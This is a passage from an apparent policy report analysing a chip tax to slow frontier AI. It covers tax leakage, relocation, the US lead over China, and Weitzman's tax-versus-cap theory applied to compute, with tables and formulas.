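where a is the US share of purchases, εf the elasticity of demand abroad and εs the elasticity of supply. With a at 0.7 and εf at 0.5, leakage is 60 per cent if the supply elasticity is 0.1, and 7 per cent if it is 2. Leakage is worst in a shortage, because makers then produce nearly the same number of chips whatever one country does. The table gives the full result for a 50 per cent US tax, if buyers everywhere have a demand elasticity of 0.5.

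| | Supply elasticity 0.1 | Supply elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US purchases | −8% | −16% |
| Purchases elsewhere | +12% | +3% |
| Leakage | 62% | 7% |
| World purchases | −2.3% | −10.4% |
| World purchases if every country had the tax | −3.3% | −15% |

In both columns, the US tax achieves about 70 per cent of what a world tax would, which is the US share of purchases. So even when leakage is high, a national tax still achieves much of what a world tax would. When supply is rigid, neither tax achieves much, but the national tax also moves chips from American buyers to foreign ones.

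These figures leave out relocation. In the earlier example, a 50 per cent chip tax adds $3.9 million a year to the $13 million cost of a megawatt. A developer that can avoid the tax by building abroad saves money unless the foreign site costs at least 30 per cent more. With a 10 per cent tax the margin is only 6 per cent, and expensive power or a slow permit abroad could easily add more than that. In the right-hand column, moving another 10 units of data centres abroad would raise leakage from 7 to about 50 per cent. The worldwide cut would also shrink, because the tax would no longer lead the owners of those chips to buy fewer.

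The tax's effect on frontier research also depends on who uses the leaked chips. If a Brazilian bank buys accelerators that an American laboratory gave up, frontier research slows even though world compute stays the same. It does not slow if the laboratory rents those accelerators in Brazil instead. The five leading developers discussed earlier are all American, so their share of frontier compute is much higher than 70 per cent. Their freedom to rent abroad is therefore the most important source of leakage for a tax meant to slow the frontier.

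### Three places to collect the tax

A government could collect a chip tax from data centres on its territory, from importers or from the firms that design and make chips.

| Who pays | What the tax misses | Easiest way to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres in one country | All data centres abroad | Build or rent abroad |
| Importers in one country | Data centres abroad and chips made at home | Build or rent abroad, or buy domestic chips |
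| Designers or makers, on every chip they sell | Chips from makers beyond the tax's reach | Buy from an untaxed maker |

A tax on data centres covers more than an import tax because it can apply to domestically made chips and, if the law includes them, chips already in service. But both taxes leave developers free to use computers in another country. David Feith of the Hudson Institute described this problem for export controls in his testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He explained that Chinese companies had been renting chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia, which gave them computing power without moving the hardware. An American developer could likewise avoid a tax at home by renting chips abroad.

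A tax on makers removes this option, because the maker pays the same tax on a chip whether it goes to Brazil or Virginia. It is close to a worldwide tax because so few firms supply the world's AI chips. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that US production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000. The US figure presumably includes American designs made in Taiwan. If so, a tax on American designs would cover 98 to 99 per cent of their combined output.

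The United States could probably impose such a tax alone, since Nvidia and Google are American companies. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the tax would have to apply equally to every chip, wherever it went. Designers could also try to avoid the tax by moving their chip business to a foreign company. A tax collected at the factory would be harder to avoid, but it would need the help of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, and of South Korea, where Samsung could take orders that TSMC lost.

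Other governments have reasons to resist. Their companies would pay more for chips, and the US government would collect the money. A government that wanted data centres could restore the incentive to relocate by refunding the tax to anyone who built there. At $15,000 per accelerator, refunds for 100,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion, which a rich state could afford. Governments could also retaliate. Feith reports that the Trump administration shelved a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them after Beijing threatened retaliation.

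Untaxed chipmakers would gain customers. If taxed makers passed on a 50 per cent tax in full, an untaxed chip that had cost a third more for the same work would become cheaper. A new designer outside the United States could order untaxed chips from TSMC unless the tax also applied at the factory. Feith warns that a similar gap in export controls may let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. The longer a tax lasts, the more worthwhile it is to build a chip industry that avoids it, and China has the most reason to do so.

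### How much of the gap China could fill

China could replace very little of the lost compute today. If a tax reduced American chip output by 10 per cent, the loss would equal 689,000 B300s, or 4 to 11 times Huawei's likely output in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a somewhat higher estimate for Huawei, with total computing power equal to 4 per cent of Nvidia's this year and a smaller share after that. Huawei's individual chips are also less powerful. Feith says Nvidia's best chip has five to eight times the performance of Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

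Dylan Patel estimates that China's share of new AI data-centre capacity has fallen from 30–35 per cent in 2022 to less than 10 per cent. He attributes this partly to export controls and partly to American investors being quicker to fund AI start-ups. Much of China's capacity uses foreign chips. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. A national tax that left more Nvidia chips for foreign buyers could therefore help China more through smuggling and rented capacity than through Huawei. A tax on chip makers would not leave more chips for foreign buyers.

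The position could change around 2028, when Patel expects Chinese factories to start producing many millions of chips a year, enough for 5 to 10 gigawatts of new data centres. He still expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in total that year, out of more than 200 worldwide. He thinks China could reasonably add 50 gigawatts in 2029, though if most of the chips were Chinese, they might do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones.

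This depends heavily on chipmaking equipment. Feith complains that China still buys large amounts of it, from American firms through loopholes and from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Patel says that China subsidizes its chip industry more than the rest of the world combined. These are forecasts from people with strong views, and Feith was arguing for tighter controls. But they agree that China is far behind now, and going by Patel's numbers, that may start to change at an awkward time for a chip tax. A tax passed in 2027 would take several years to have its full effect, and would reach it at about the time Chinese supply took off.

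### A slower frontier and a smaller lead

The leading developers set the pace of the world frontier. A tax that delays American developers slows the frontier as long as they remain ahead, but it also shortens their lead if their rivals don't slow down as well. If the delay is long enough, another country's developers take the lead, and delaying American developers further doesn't slow the frontier any more.

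Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. The best openly downloadable Chinese model was six to seven months behind on the tests of hacking skill described earlier, and some delays at Chinese laboratories suggest the gap is growing. However, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American ones. Public comparisons may understate the lead, because American companies keep some of their best models private.

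The tax's effect on the world's pace also depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy American models. A developer that relies on distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) cannot learn from a model that doesn't exist yet, so a delay in the United States delays that developer too. The table assumes a US lead of seven months and a tax that applies only to American developers.

| Delay to US models | If Chinese models lose no time | If they lose half as much time | If they lose the same time |
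| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | Frontier 2 months later, US ahead by 5 | 2 months later, US ahead by 6 | 2 months later, US ahead by 7 |
| 6 months | 6 months later, US ahead by 1 | 6 months later, US ahead by 4 | 6 months later, US ahead by 7 |
| 12 months | 7 months later, China ahead by 5 | 12 months later, US ahead by 1 | 12 months later, US ahead by 7 |

In the bottom left cell, the frontier slows at first, while American developers still set it. The delay grows gradually, and once it passes seven months, Chinese developers move in front. The United States has then given up its lead for a seven-month delay, and its government can't delay the frontier any further. The right-hand column is the extreme case, where followers depend entirely on the leader. The truth is probably between the two columns, since Chinese laboratories do original research but have much less compute to extend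 the frontier alone.

A 50 per cent US tax would cause a much smaller delay. If purchases match those in the leakage table and compute grows fourfold a year, the tax would delay American developers by about three to seven weeks, at most a quarter of a seven-month lead. If China could buy its share of the extra chips sold abroad, China would gain up to another month. Export controls should prevent most of that gain, but they would not stop smuggling.

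### The competitiveness objection

ITIF argues that an AI tax would not slow global AI development and "would only ensure that AI investment and innovation are directed elsewhere". It points out that AI companies are already looking abroad for sites because of opposition at home. Brazil and Mexico have become popular, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to be a data-centre hub. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo made the argument more cautiously, warning in the *Wall Street Journal* that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

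ITIF's claim implies that leakage is 100 per cent. That could be roughly true of a heavy tax on American data centres, if companies found enough power and land abroad. It is much less plausible for a tax on chip makers, because relocating would not avoid it. Restrepo's wording allows for the difference between a light tax and a heavy one, and is hard to disagree with.

The objection also combines two losses. If OpenAI trains its next model in the Emirates, the United States loses construction work, tax revenue and some control over the site, but an American company still leads. The model's weights might be easier to steal there, which would harm safety. If OpenAI instead falls behind a Chinese developer, the United States loses the lead. Moving data centres abroad helps American developers avoid the second loss, so a tax can't cause both in full.

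One reply to the objection is that a country with a large lead can slow down and stay ahead. In a May policy paper, Anthropic argued that America and its allies already had the advantage and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. Dario Amodei's September essay linked a slowdown to measures that would preserve the lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Better controls would lengthen the lead, and a slowdown would then give up some of it for safety.

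This reply works best for a modest tax. A delay of a few weeks uses up little of the lead but gives safety researchers little time, while a delay of six months would be far more useful to them but could use up nearly the whole lead. The lead may also come to matter more. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as Patel expects, a six-month lead will mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today.

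A tax is also a poor way to use a lead, because most of the delay comes too early. A leader that was seven months ahead when a model behaved alarmingly could stop and study it. After a heavy chip tax, it might be only one month ahead and under much more pressure to continue.

### Matching the tax abroad and at the border

If other countries adopted the same tax, their developers would slow down too, and no one would gain by relocating. The United States and China account for up to 80 per cent of new capacity, and a US tax that spread to every country except China would cover more than 90 per cent. The US government could encourage this by charging chipmakers the tax and crediting them for any chip tax paid in the buyer's country. A French buyer would then owe $15,000 on an accelerator whether or not France had a chip tax, and the French government could collect that money by passing one.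 The 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax uses a similar incentive.

Without such an agreement, a government could adjust the tax at its border. It would charge its own developers for chips they use abroad, which removes the gain from moving there. It would also charge foreign developers when they sell AI services in its market, so that they have no advantage over domestic ones.

The charge on foreign services could be based on the tax the developer would have paid if its compute were in the United States. In the earlier example, that is $3.9 million a year for each megawatt. A foreign developer earning $20 million a year per megawatt across all its compute would owe about 20 per cent of its American sales, and one earning $13 million would owe 30 per cent. Officials would need to know how much compute a foreign company uses, and a Chinese company would have little reason to report it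 honestly.

Free models are a bigger gap in a border charge. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and run them on a suitable computer, so there is no sale to charge. An American firm that runs one on taxed chips pays the tax on inference, but nobody pays it on the training. A border charge therefore couldn't protect American companies from free foreign models, though it could protect them from cheap foreign subscriptions.

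A full border adjustment also refunds the tax on exports, as most value-added taxes do. That would help American developers compete abroad, but it would also weaken the tax's effect on the pace of development. The same research serves customers everywhere, so a developer that made half its sales abroad could recover half the tax on its research chips. A tax designed to slow the frontier should therefore apply to imports and foreign sites without refunding exports, even though this would put American companies at some disadvantage in other markets.

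### How Washington and Beijing answered the slowdown calls

Neither government has proposed anything like a matched tax. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House science and technology council, replied that the companies could slow down without the government's help.

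In his reply, Sacks ignores the race among the companies, which a tax on all of them would address. Trump's argument is the competitiveness objection in its simplest form, and it applies to any slowdown that China doesn't share. Amodei accepts part of it, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. He also concedes that a verifiable limit on both countries may be out of reach (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

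China objected to the essay's demand for restrictions on China. According to Castillo and Chan, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The chip controls that protect the American lead also give Beijing a reason to refuse cooperation, which makes it difficult to pursue both a longer lead and a joint slowdown.

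Xi Jinping promoted Chinese AI the same weekend at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, reports that Xi proposed a China-led community for open-source AI and invited members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July. The summit's joint declaration did not include the proposal. Wider use of free Chinese models would make a US tax easier to avoid.

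At a summit in Washington later in September, the two leaders set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the meeting brought no major breakthroughs. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese account of their talks mentions no specific safety mechanism. A shared tax would require much more trust than an incident channel, since each side would have to believe that the other was collecting the tax and not returning the money as subsidies.

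American policy may be less settled than Trump's position suggests. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called in September for action to slow AI development, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. But Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Trump can also veto a tax.

Trump has nevertheless proposed a tax that resembles one half of a border adjustment. On 20 November he said that American companies could build data centres abroad but would face "a tremendous tax" if they did. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump singled out a project in Finland, gave no rate or date, and had not yet told his officials. Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centres. He also claimed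 that the United States is 10 years ahead of China in chipmaking, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. Feith's comparison suggests a smaller gap, since in June Huawei's newest chip still lagged an Nvidia chip from 2022, but if Trump believes in a 10-year lead, he has less reason than most to fear a delay of a few weeks.

A tax on overseas data centres would remove most of the gain from relocation if it were combined with a domestic chip tax of the same size. It would need to cover rented capacity, or developers could avoid it by renting from foreign companies. Without the domestic tax, it would push data centres back to the United States, where Trump wants more of them. It could still slow AI unintentionally, because a company that gave up its site in Finland might struggle to find another at home. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize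 companies that build data centers* (2026) describes local opposition as a bottleneck for construction.

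## Price or quantity when the regulator is unsure

Even a tax collected on every chip in the world would leave companies to decide how much compute to buy. A government that wants a particular cut could instead cap compute directly. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, set out the standard method for choosing between fixing a price, as a tax does, and fixing a quantity, as a cap does.

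A regulator with full information can use either a tax or a cap. If developers would give up 5 gigawatts of compute under a tax of $10 billion per gigawatt, then ordering them to give up 5 gigawatts has the same result. Weitzman argues that, contrary to a common belief, taxes need as much information as caps, because finding the right price takes the same knowledge of costs and benefits as finding the right quantity. Faivre and Cen list the difficulty of estimating harm as an objection to corrective taxes, but it applies equally to caps.

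The two policies differ when the regulator is unsure what a cut in compute would cost. This cost is the value that developers, their customers and chip makers lose when developers use less compute. It excludes the tax itself, which only moves money to the government.

### The mistake each policy makes

Weitzman's analysis treats pollution control as the production of clean air. For AI, the equivalent good is the compute that developers forgo. Each additional gigawatt they give up costs more than the last, because they drop their least useful work first. It may also add less safety.

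Suppose the regulator expects the marginal cost (the cost of giving up one more gigawatt) to start at zero and rise by $2 billion with each gigawatt. At 5 gigawatts it reaches $10 billion. If the marginal benefit there is also $10 billion, 5 gigawatts is the right cut. But the true marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 billion higher or lower than expected, and the regulator must choose a policy before finding out which.

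| Policy | If costs are $2 billion higher | If costs are $2 billion lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax of $10 billion per gigawatt | Developers give up 4 gigawatts, and the marginal cost is $10 billion | Developers give up 6 gigawatts, and the marginal cost is $10 billion |
| Cap that removes 5 gigawatts | Developers give up 5 gigawatts, and the marginal cost is $12 billion | Developers give up 5 gigawatts, and the marginal cost is $8 billion |

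A cap fixes how much compute developers give up, regardless of the cost. Under a tax, they give up less when doing so is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves $1 billion on average compared with the cap. But giving up the fifth gigawatt, which they keep when costs are high, would have added more safety than giving up the sixth, which they do when costs are low.

That loss depends on how quickly the marginal benefit falls. If it falls by $1 billion per gigawatt, the fifth gigawatt is worth $10.5 billion and the sixth $9.5 billion. The average loss is $0.5 billion, so the tax is better by $0.5 billion. If the marginal benefit falls by $6 billion per gigawatt, they are worth $13 billion and $7 billion. The average loss is $3 billion, so the cap is better by $2 billion.

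The general formula follows the same steps. Let C″ be the slope of marginal cost and B″ the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. Let θ be the cost shock, the difference between true and expected marginal cost, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If q* is the right cut on average and t is the tax, then close to q*

marginal cost = t + θ + C″ × (q − q*)

Developers give up compute until the marginal cost equals t, so they miss the target by −θ/C″. Compared with the cap, this saves θ²/(2C″) in cost and loses |B″|/2 × (θ/C″)² in benefit. On average θ² equals σ², which gives

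advantage of the tax = σ²/(2C″) − |B″|σ²/(2C″²) = σ²(C″ − |B″|)/(2C″²)

In the example, σ² is 4 and C″ is 2, so the formula gives 0.5 when |B″| is 1 and −2 when |B″| is 6. A tax is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a cap is better when marginal benefit is steeper. Greater uncertainty about cost increases the difference between the two policies but doesn't change which is better.

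Uncertainty about harm drops out of the formula. Adar and Griffin also found this in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976). Developers respond to the tax, not the danger, so a regulator who misjudges the danger gets the same wrong amount of compute under a tax or a cap. The hundredfold range of tax rates from the earlier estimates of harm is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a cap.

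### Danger thresholds and smooth harm

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that harms with sharp jumps, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control, call for caps, while harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment, suit taxes. *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes hard limits on compute, similarly argues that capping the computation that goes into a neural network could probably prevent runaway superintelligence.

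The formula gives an estimate of how steeply harm must rise for a cap to be better than a tax. Suppose makers can supply any number of chips at the same price, and the elasticity of demand is ε. At the right tax rate t, the marginal harm equals the tax. A cap is then better if each 1 per cent of extra compute raises the marginal harm by more than (1+t)/(εt) per cent.

| Elasticity of demand | Right tax is 50% | Right tax is 100% | Right tax is 330% |
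| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 15% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1.3% |

The table shows that if the right tax is modest, a cap is better only when marginal harm rises fairly steeply with compute. As a rough comparison, Gan's calibrated scenario puts three quarters of the danger of an 18-month development period in the last three months, when compute grows by only about 40 per cent. A unit of compute added in those months carries about six times as much danger as one added earlier. Marginal harm therefore rises by about 2.5 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in compute. At an elasticity of 1, that rise favours a cap if the right tax is 100 per cent or more. At an elasticity of 0.5, it does not quite favour a cap even if the right tax is 330 per cent. Part of the rise in Gan's scenario comes from AI speeding up research, so the effect of compute alone would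 be smaller.

The formula assumes smooth curves, so it does not hold when harm jumps suddenly. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the government only offers a price for flights, too few aircraft may turn up, which would be disastrous, or more than are needed, which would be wasteful. Suppose likewise that a catastrophe follows unless developers give up at least 5 gigawatts. The $10 billion tax in the first example then fails half the time. A $12 billion tax always achieves at least 5 gigawatts, but developers give up 7 when costs are low. The cap prevents the catastrophe without wasting those two extra gigawatts, which cost $20 billion, or $10 billion on average over both cases.

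The cap can do this only if the regulator knows where the threshold is. Suppose the regulator thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60 gigawatts of total compute. Each gigawatt in that range then adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, so the expected harm rises in a straight line, which favours a tax. If safety tests narrowed the range to between 39 and 41 gigawatts, a cap at 39 would remove the danger while giving up at most 2 gigawatts of safe compute. Better testing therefore strengthens the case for a cap.

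For an extinction-level threshold, though, the choice between a tax and a limit may not matter much. At the earlier value of $3,300 trillion for all American lives, avoiding 2.5 percentage points of risk is worth about $80 trillion, far more than a gigawatt of compute is worth. The right policy is then to stay below 20 gigawatts, and a plain limit does that more simply than a prohibitive tax. Calero similarly accepts that a full pause may be right if harm rises abruptly and there is no warning of where the dangerous capabilities begin.

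A compute cap also gives less certainty than the formula implies, because the threshold probably depends on capability, and better algorithms keep raising capability even under a fixed cap.

### Why inelastic demand favours a tax

Inelastic demand for chips favours a tax over a cap in Weitzman's formula, although critics of a chip tax often object that developers want chips too badly to be put off by the price. Buyers give up 10 per cent of their chips after a price rise of 11 per cent if the elasticity is 1, but only after a rise of 69 per cent if it is 0.2. The marginal cost of giving up chips is therefore steep when demand is inelastic, and a cap that is slightly too tight forces developers to give up very valuable work.

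The formula compares a tax and a cap that cut purchases by the same amount on average. If chip makers pass on the whole tax and the elasticity of demand is 0.2, it takes a 69 per cent tax to match a cap that cuts purchases by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent tax would cut purchases by only 2 per cent, so the argument that a tax is best because demand is inelastic does not support such a moderate rate.

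Rigid supply has the same effect as inelastic demand, because makers lose a large profit on every chip they don't sell. In the earlier example with a demand elasticity of 0.5, cutting chip sales by 10 per cent takes a tax of about 30 per cent if supply is flexible and about 250 per cent if it is rigid.

The tax's advantage shrinks again when marginal cost becomes very steep. With σ² at 4 and |B″| at 1, the advantage peaks at $0.5 billion when C″ is 2 and falls to about $0.1 billion when C″ is 20. Weitzman explains that in situations such as fixed capacity, a tax and a cap lead to nearly the same quantity, so considerations outside the formula should decide between them.

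Politics is one reason to prefer a cap. A legislature that would never pass a 250 per cent tax might pass a cap that makes the same cut. The lost compute would be worth the same either way, but under a cap developers and chip makers would not also pay the tax. If the highest rate that could pass is 50 per cent, the choice during a shortage is between a tax that removes about 3 per cent of chips and a cap that removes as many as the legislature wants. For anyone who wants a substantial delay soon, that difference outweighs the tax's small theoretical advantage.

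### When the elasticity itself is uncertain

A regulator who misjudges how flexible chip supply is can set a tax that misses its target by a long way. Suppose the regulator wants a 10 per cent cut in chips. If it expects flexible supply and sets a 30 per cent tax, but supply is rigid, the tax removes about 2 per cent of chips. If it expects rigid supply and sets a 250 per cent tax, but supply is flexible, the tax removes about 40 per cent. A cap would remove 10 per cent in every case, but the value lost with the last chip removed could be from 30 to 250 per cent of the price its maker receives.

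Weitzman shows in a footnote that uncertainty about how strongly producers respond favours a cap, because the loss of benefit grows with the square of the error. In the first example, the tax did better than the cap by $0.5 billion when |B″| was 1. That advantage disappears if developers are equally likely to ignore a change in cost or to respond twice as strongly as expected.

This result doesn't carry over directly to chips. Weitzman adds uncertainty about the slope of marginal cost to separate uncertainty about its height, but a chip buyer's marginal cost starts near zero whatever the elasticity, because the first chips it gives up are worth barely more than their price. If marginal cost starts at zero and is equally likely to rise by $1 billion or $3 billion per gigawatt, the best tax beats the best cap as long as |B″| is below 2, the average slope. This is the ordinary rule, with no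 extra advantage for the cap. Adar and Griffin likewise find that the choice depends on how uncertainty enters the model.

The ordinary rule also relies on shocks being fairly small, because Weitzman's approximation holds only close to the target. Frontier compute is growing several-fold a year, so a forecast of it can easily be wrong by more than the cut the regulator wants.

### When costs and dangers rise together

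The formula assumes that the cost of giving up compute varies independently of the danger. Weitzman gave a correction in 1974 for cases where it doesn't. If unexpected changes in marginal cost and marginal benefit have a covariance of k, the tax's advantage falls by k/C″. Even so, for two decades most environmental economists treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between a tax and a cap. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) challenged this view for cases where uncertain costs and benefits are correlated.

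For frontier AI, the costs and benefits of giving up chips probably rise together. A breakthrough that lets AI do more of its own research makes each chip worth more to developers, which raises the cost of giving it up. It probably also makes each chip more dangerous, which raises the benefit. Under a fixed tax, developers would respond by buying more chips just when the case for restraint was strongest, while a cap would still limit how many they could buy.

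Even a weak link between marginal benefit and marginal cost can change the result. In the example where the tax leads by $0.5 billion, suppose the marginal benefit is $0.5 billion higher than expected whenever the marginal cost is $2 billion higher, and $0.5 billion lower whenever the marginal cost is $2 billion lower. The covariance is then 1, which eliminates the tax's lead. If the marginal benefit moves by the full $2 billion, the cap leads by $1.5 billion.

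A tax does better than a cap under other shocks. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced models, compute would become both less dangerous and more valuable, because customers would trust the models with more work. A tax would let developers expand, while a cap would hold them back unnecessarily. Someone who expects AI to become valuable mainly by becoming trustworthy should therefore lean towards a tax. But worries about frontier AI centre on new capabilities arriving before anyone can control them, so the shocks that favour a cap seem more important to guard against.

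### Which buyers cause the harm

A regulator may also be unsure who causes the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it. The regulator may use any schedule of charges, including rates that rise with the amount bought, and judges each schedule by its worst possible outcome.

If the regulator doesn't know how buyers' keenness relates to the harm they do, or if the keenest buyers tend to do the most harm per unit, the best policy is a ceiling on each buyer's purchases, with no tax below it. In the worst case for a tax, the largest buyer causes all the harm, pays the tax and keeps buying. If the keenest buyers tend to do less harm than others, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best.

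Frontier developers are among the most eager buyers of chips, and most people who want to slow AI development think these developers cause the most danger per chip. If so, Kang's analysis supports a cap on each company's chips, set high enough that hospitals and start-ups never reach it. But this conclusion depends on judging policies only by their worst case. A regulator with good evidence about which companies cause the harm could do better with a policy based on that evidence.

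Having more developers favours the tax in Weitzman's comparison of a tax with separate fixed quotas, because their unexpected costs partly cancel out and the total quantity varies less. In the example where the cap is better by $2 billion, the two policies would be equally good if there were three similar developers with independent costs. But AI developers' costs are probably correlated, because they use the same chips, compete for the same customers and borrow each other's ideas. With a correlation of 0.5, the cap would still be better by $1 billion.

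### Harm that lasts

If the danger depends on the total amount of compute, harm accumulates from year to year. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extend Weitzman's formula to this case. They multiply |B″| by a factor for how long the harm lasts and by another for how long cost shocks last. When the benefits don't grow over time, the first factor is

(1 + r) ÷ [1 + r − (1 − δ)²]

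where r is the yearly interest rate and δ the share of the stock that disappears each year. With interest at 5 per cent and a fifth of chips wearing out each year, the factor is about 2.6. In the example with C″ at 2 and |B″| at 1, this is enough to turn the tax's lead of $0.5 billion into a lead of about $0.3 billion for the cap. For harm that never fades, such as the spread of dangerous knowledge, the factor is 21.

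Lasting cost shocks favour a cap too, because under a tax the errors in quantity build up instead of cancelling out. Parsons and Taschini (2011) argue that the usual case for taxing a pollutant that accumulates holds only if every cost shock is temporary. A better algorithm is a permanent shock, and if it makes compute more valuable, developers will buy more than the regulator expected every year until the tax changes.

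Weitzman notes that the choice between price and quantity would not matter if the regulator could adjust either one continually and producers responded at once. A regulator can raise a tax that cuts too little compute, and a year's error is tolerable for harms like unemployment, but an irreversible catastrophe cannot be corrected. Baldursson (2004) re-examines Weitzman's question, arguing that irreversibility is likely to matter for the choice of policy. For AI, using too little compute for a year mostly postpones benefits, while using too much could end them. This justifies a stricter policy, whether a tax or a cap, and the earlier $12 billion tax is an example of what the extra strictness can cost when the regulator uses only a tax.

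A regulator could also limit the danger directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a cap on the monthly chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. The length of the delay is then uncertain, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. In the paper's scenario, the final model's risk without protection would be about 57 times the limit. Bringing it under the limit takes at least 17 months if developers devote all their compute to safety. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, it takes 34 months, which misses the paper's 30-month deadline for staying ahead of a rival. Rules that set how developers divide their compute instead fix the dates and leave the risk uncertain.

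### What carbon pricing teaches

Most of this theory comes from debates about pollution, where economists generally favour a carbon tax over a cap. Newell and Pizer estimate that a price would bring almost five times the gain of a quantity limit. The main reason is that one year's emissions are tiny compared with the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so the last tonne emitted in a year does almost the same damage as the first. The marginal benefit of cutting emissions is therefore nearly flat. Weitzman (2018) gives the same explanation in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*.

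AI compute lacks this property. Newell and Pizer warn that their general preference for a price may not hold when the existing stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions are 1.5 times the stock at the start of the year. A single year can take developers to capabilities that nobody has studied, so the last chip of the year could be much more dangerous than the first. The strongest argument for a carbon tax therefore doesn't apply to a chip tax, though this doesn't prove that a cap is better.

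Economists debating carbon policy also generally treat costs and benefits as largely unrelated. Weitzman thinks this assumption suits climate change especially well, since a firm's cost of cutting emissions has little to do with how sensitive the climate is. But *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) finds that lasting technology shocks move the cost and benefit curves together, and that this matters as much as the curves' slopes. For AI, costs and benefits are more directly connected, because the same advance in capability can raise both the value of a chip and its danger.

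A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so firms in a carbon market can trade allowances without increasing the damage. Calero points out that a unit of compute at a frontier developer is not equivalent to one at a start-up. If the start-up sells its allowance to the developer, total compute stays the same but the danger rises. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds more generally that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes. A uniform chip tax has a similar problem, since it also lets compute go to whoever will pay most.

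Some carbon markets described as having a cap do not fix the quantity of emissions. Bornstein and Bedi, whose AI cap-and-trade proposal draws on these markets, describe benchmarking as the most common way to give out free allowances. A steelmaker, for instance, receives allowances for each tonne of steel it makes, so it gets more as its output grows. A compute market built the same way could make AI more efficient while total compute kept rising.

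Newell and Pizer's result on how strict a policy should be does carry over to chips. Other things equal, flat marginal benefits favour both a price and a small cut, while steep ones favour both a quantity limit and a large cut. Someone who wants to trim AI compute by 5 per cent because each chip does a little harm therefore has good reason to prefer a tax, but anyone who fears a dangerous threshold just ahead should want a cap, and probably a much deeper cut.

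Carbon markets often let firms save allowances for later years or borrow from future ones. Weitzman finds that in a simple two-period model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than allowing this flexibility. For AI, it could also be dangerous, because a developer could save three years of compute allowances, use them all on one training run, and cross the threshold the cap was meant to protect.

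## Compute caps, training thresholds and licences compared with a tax

Weitzman's theory compares a tax on compute with a cap on the same compute, but governments and companies have proposed a wider range of limits for AI. These apply to a single training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to research, the purchase of chips, or the use of a new model in building the next one. A tax may work better than one of these limits and worse than another.

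### Thresholds that trigger duties

The compute thresholds already in law impose duties on developers but don't limit how large a model they can train. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the two state laws as transparency legislation and argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

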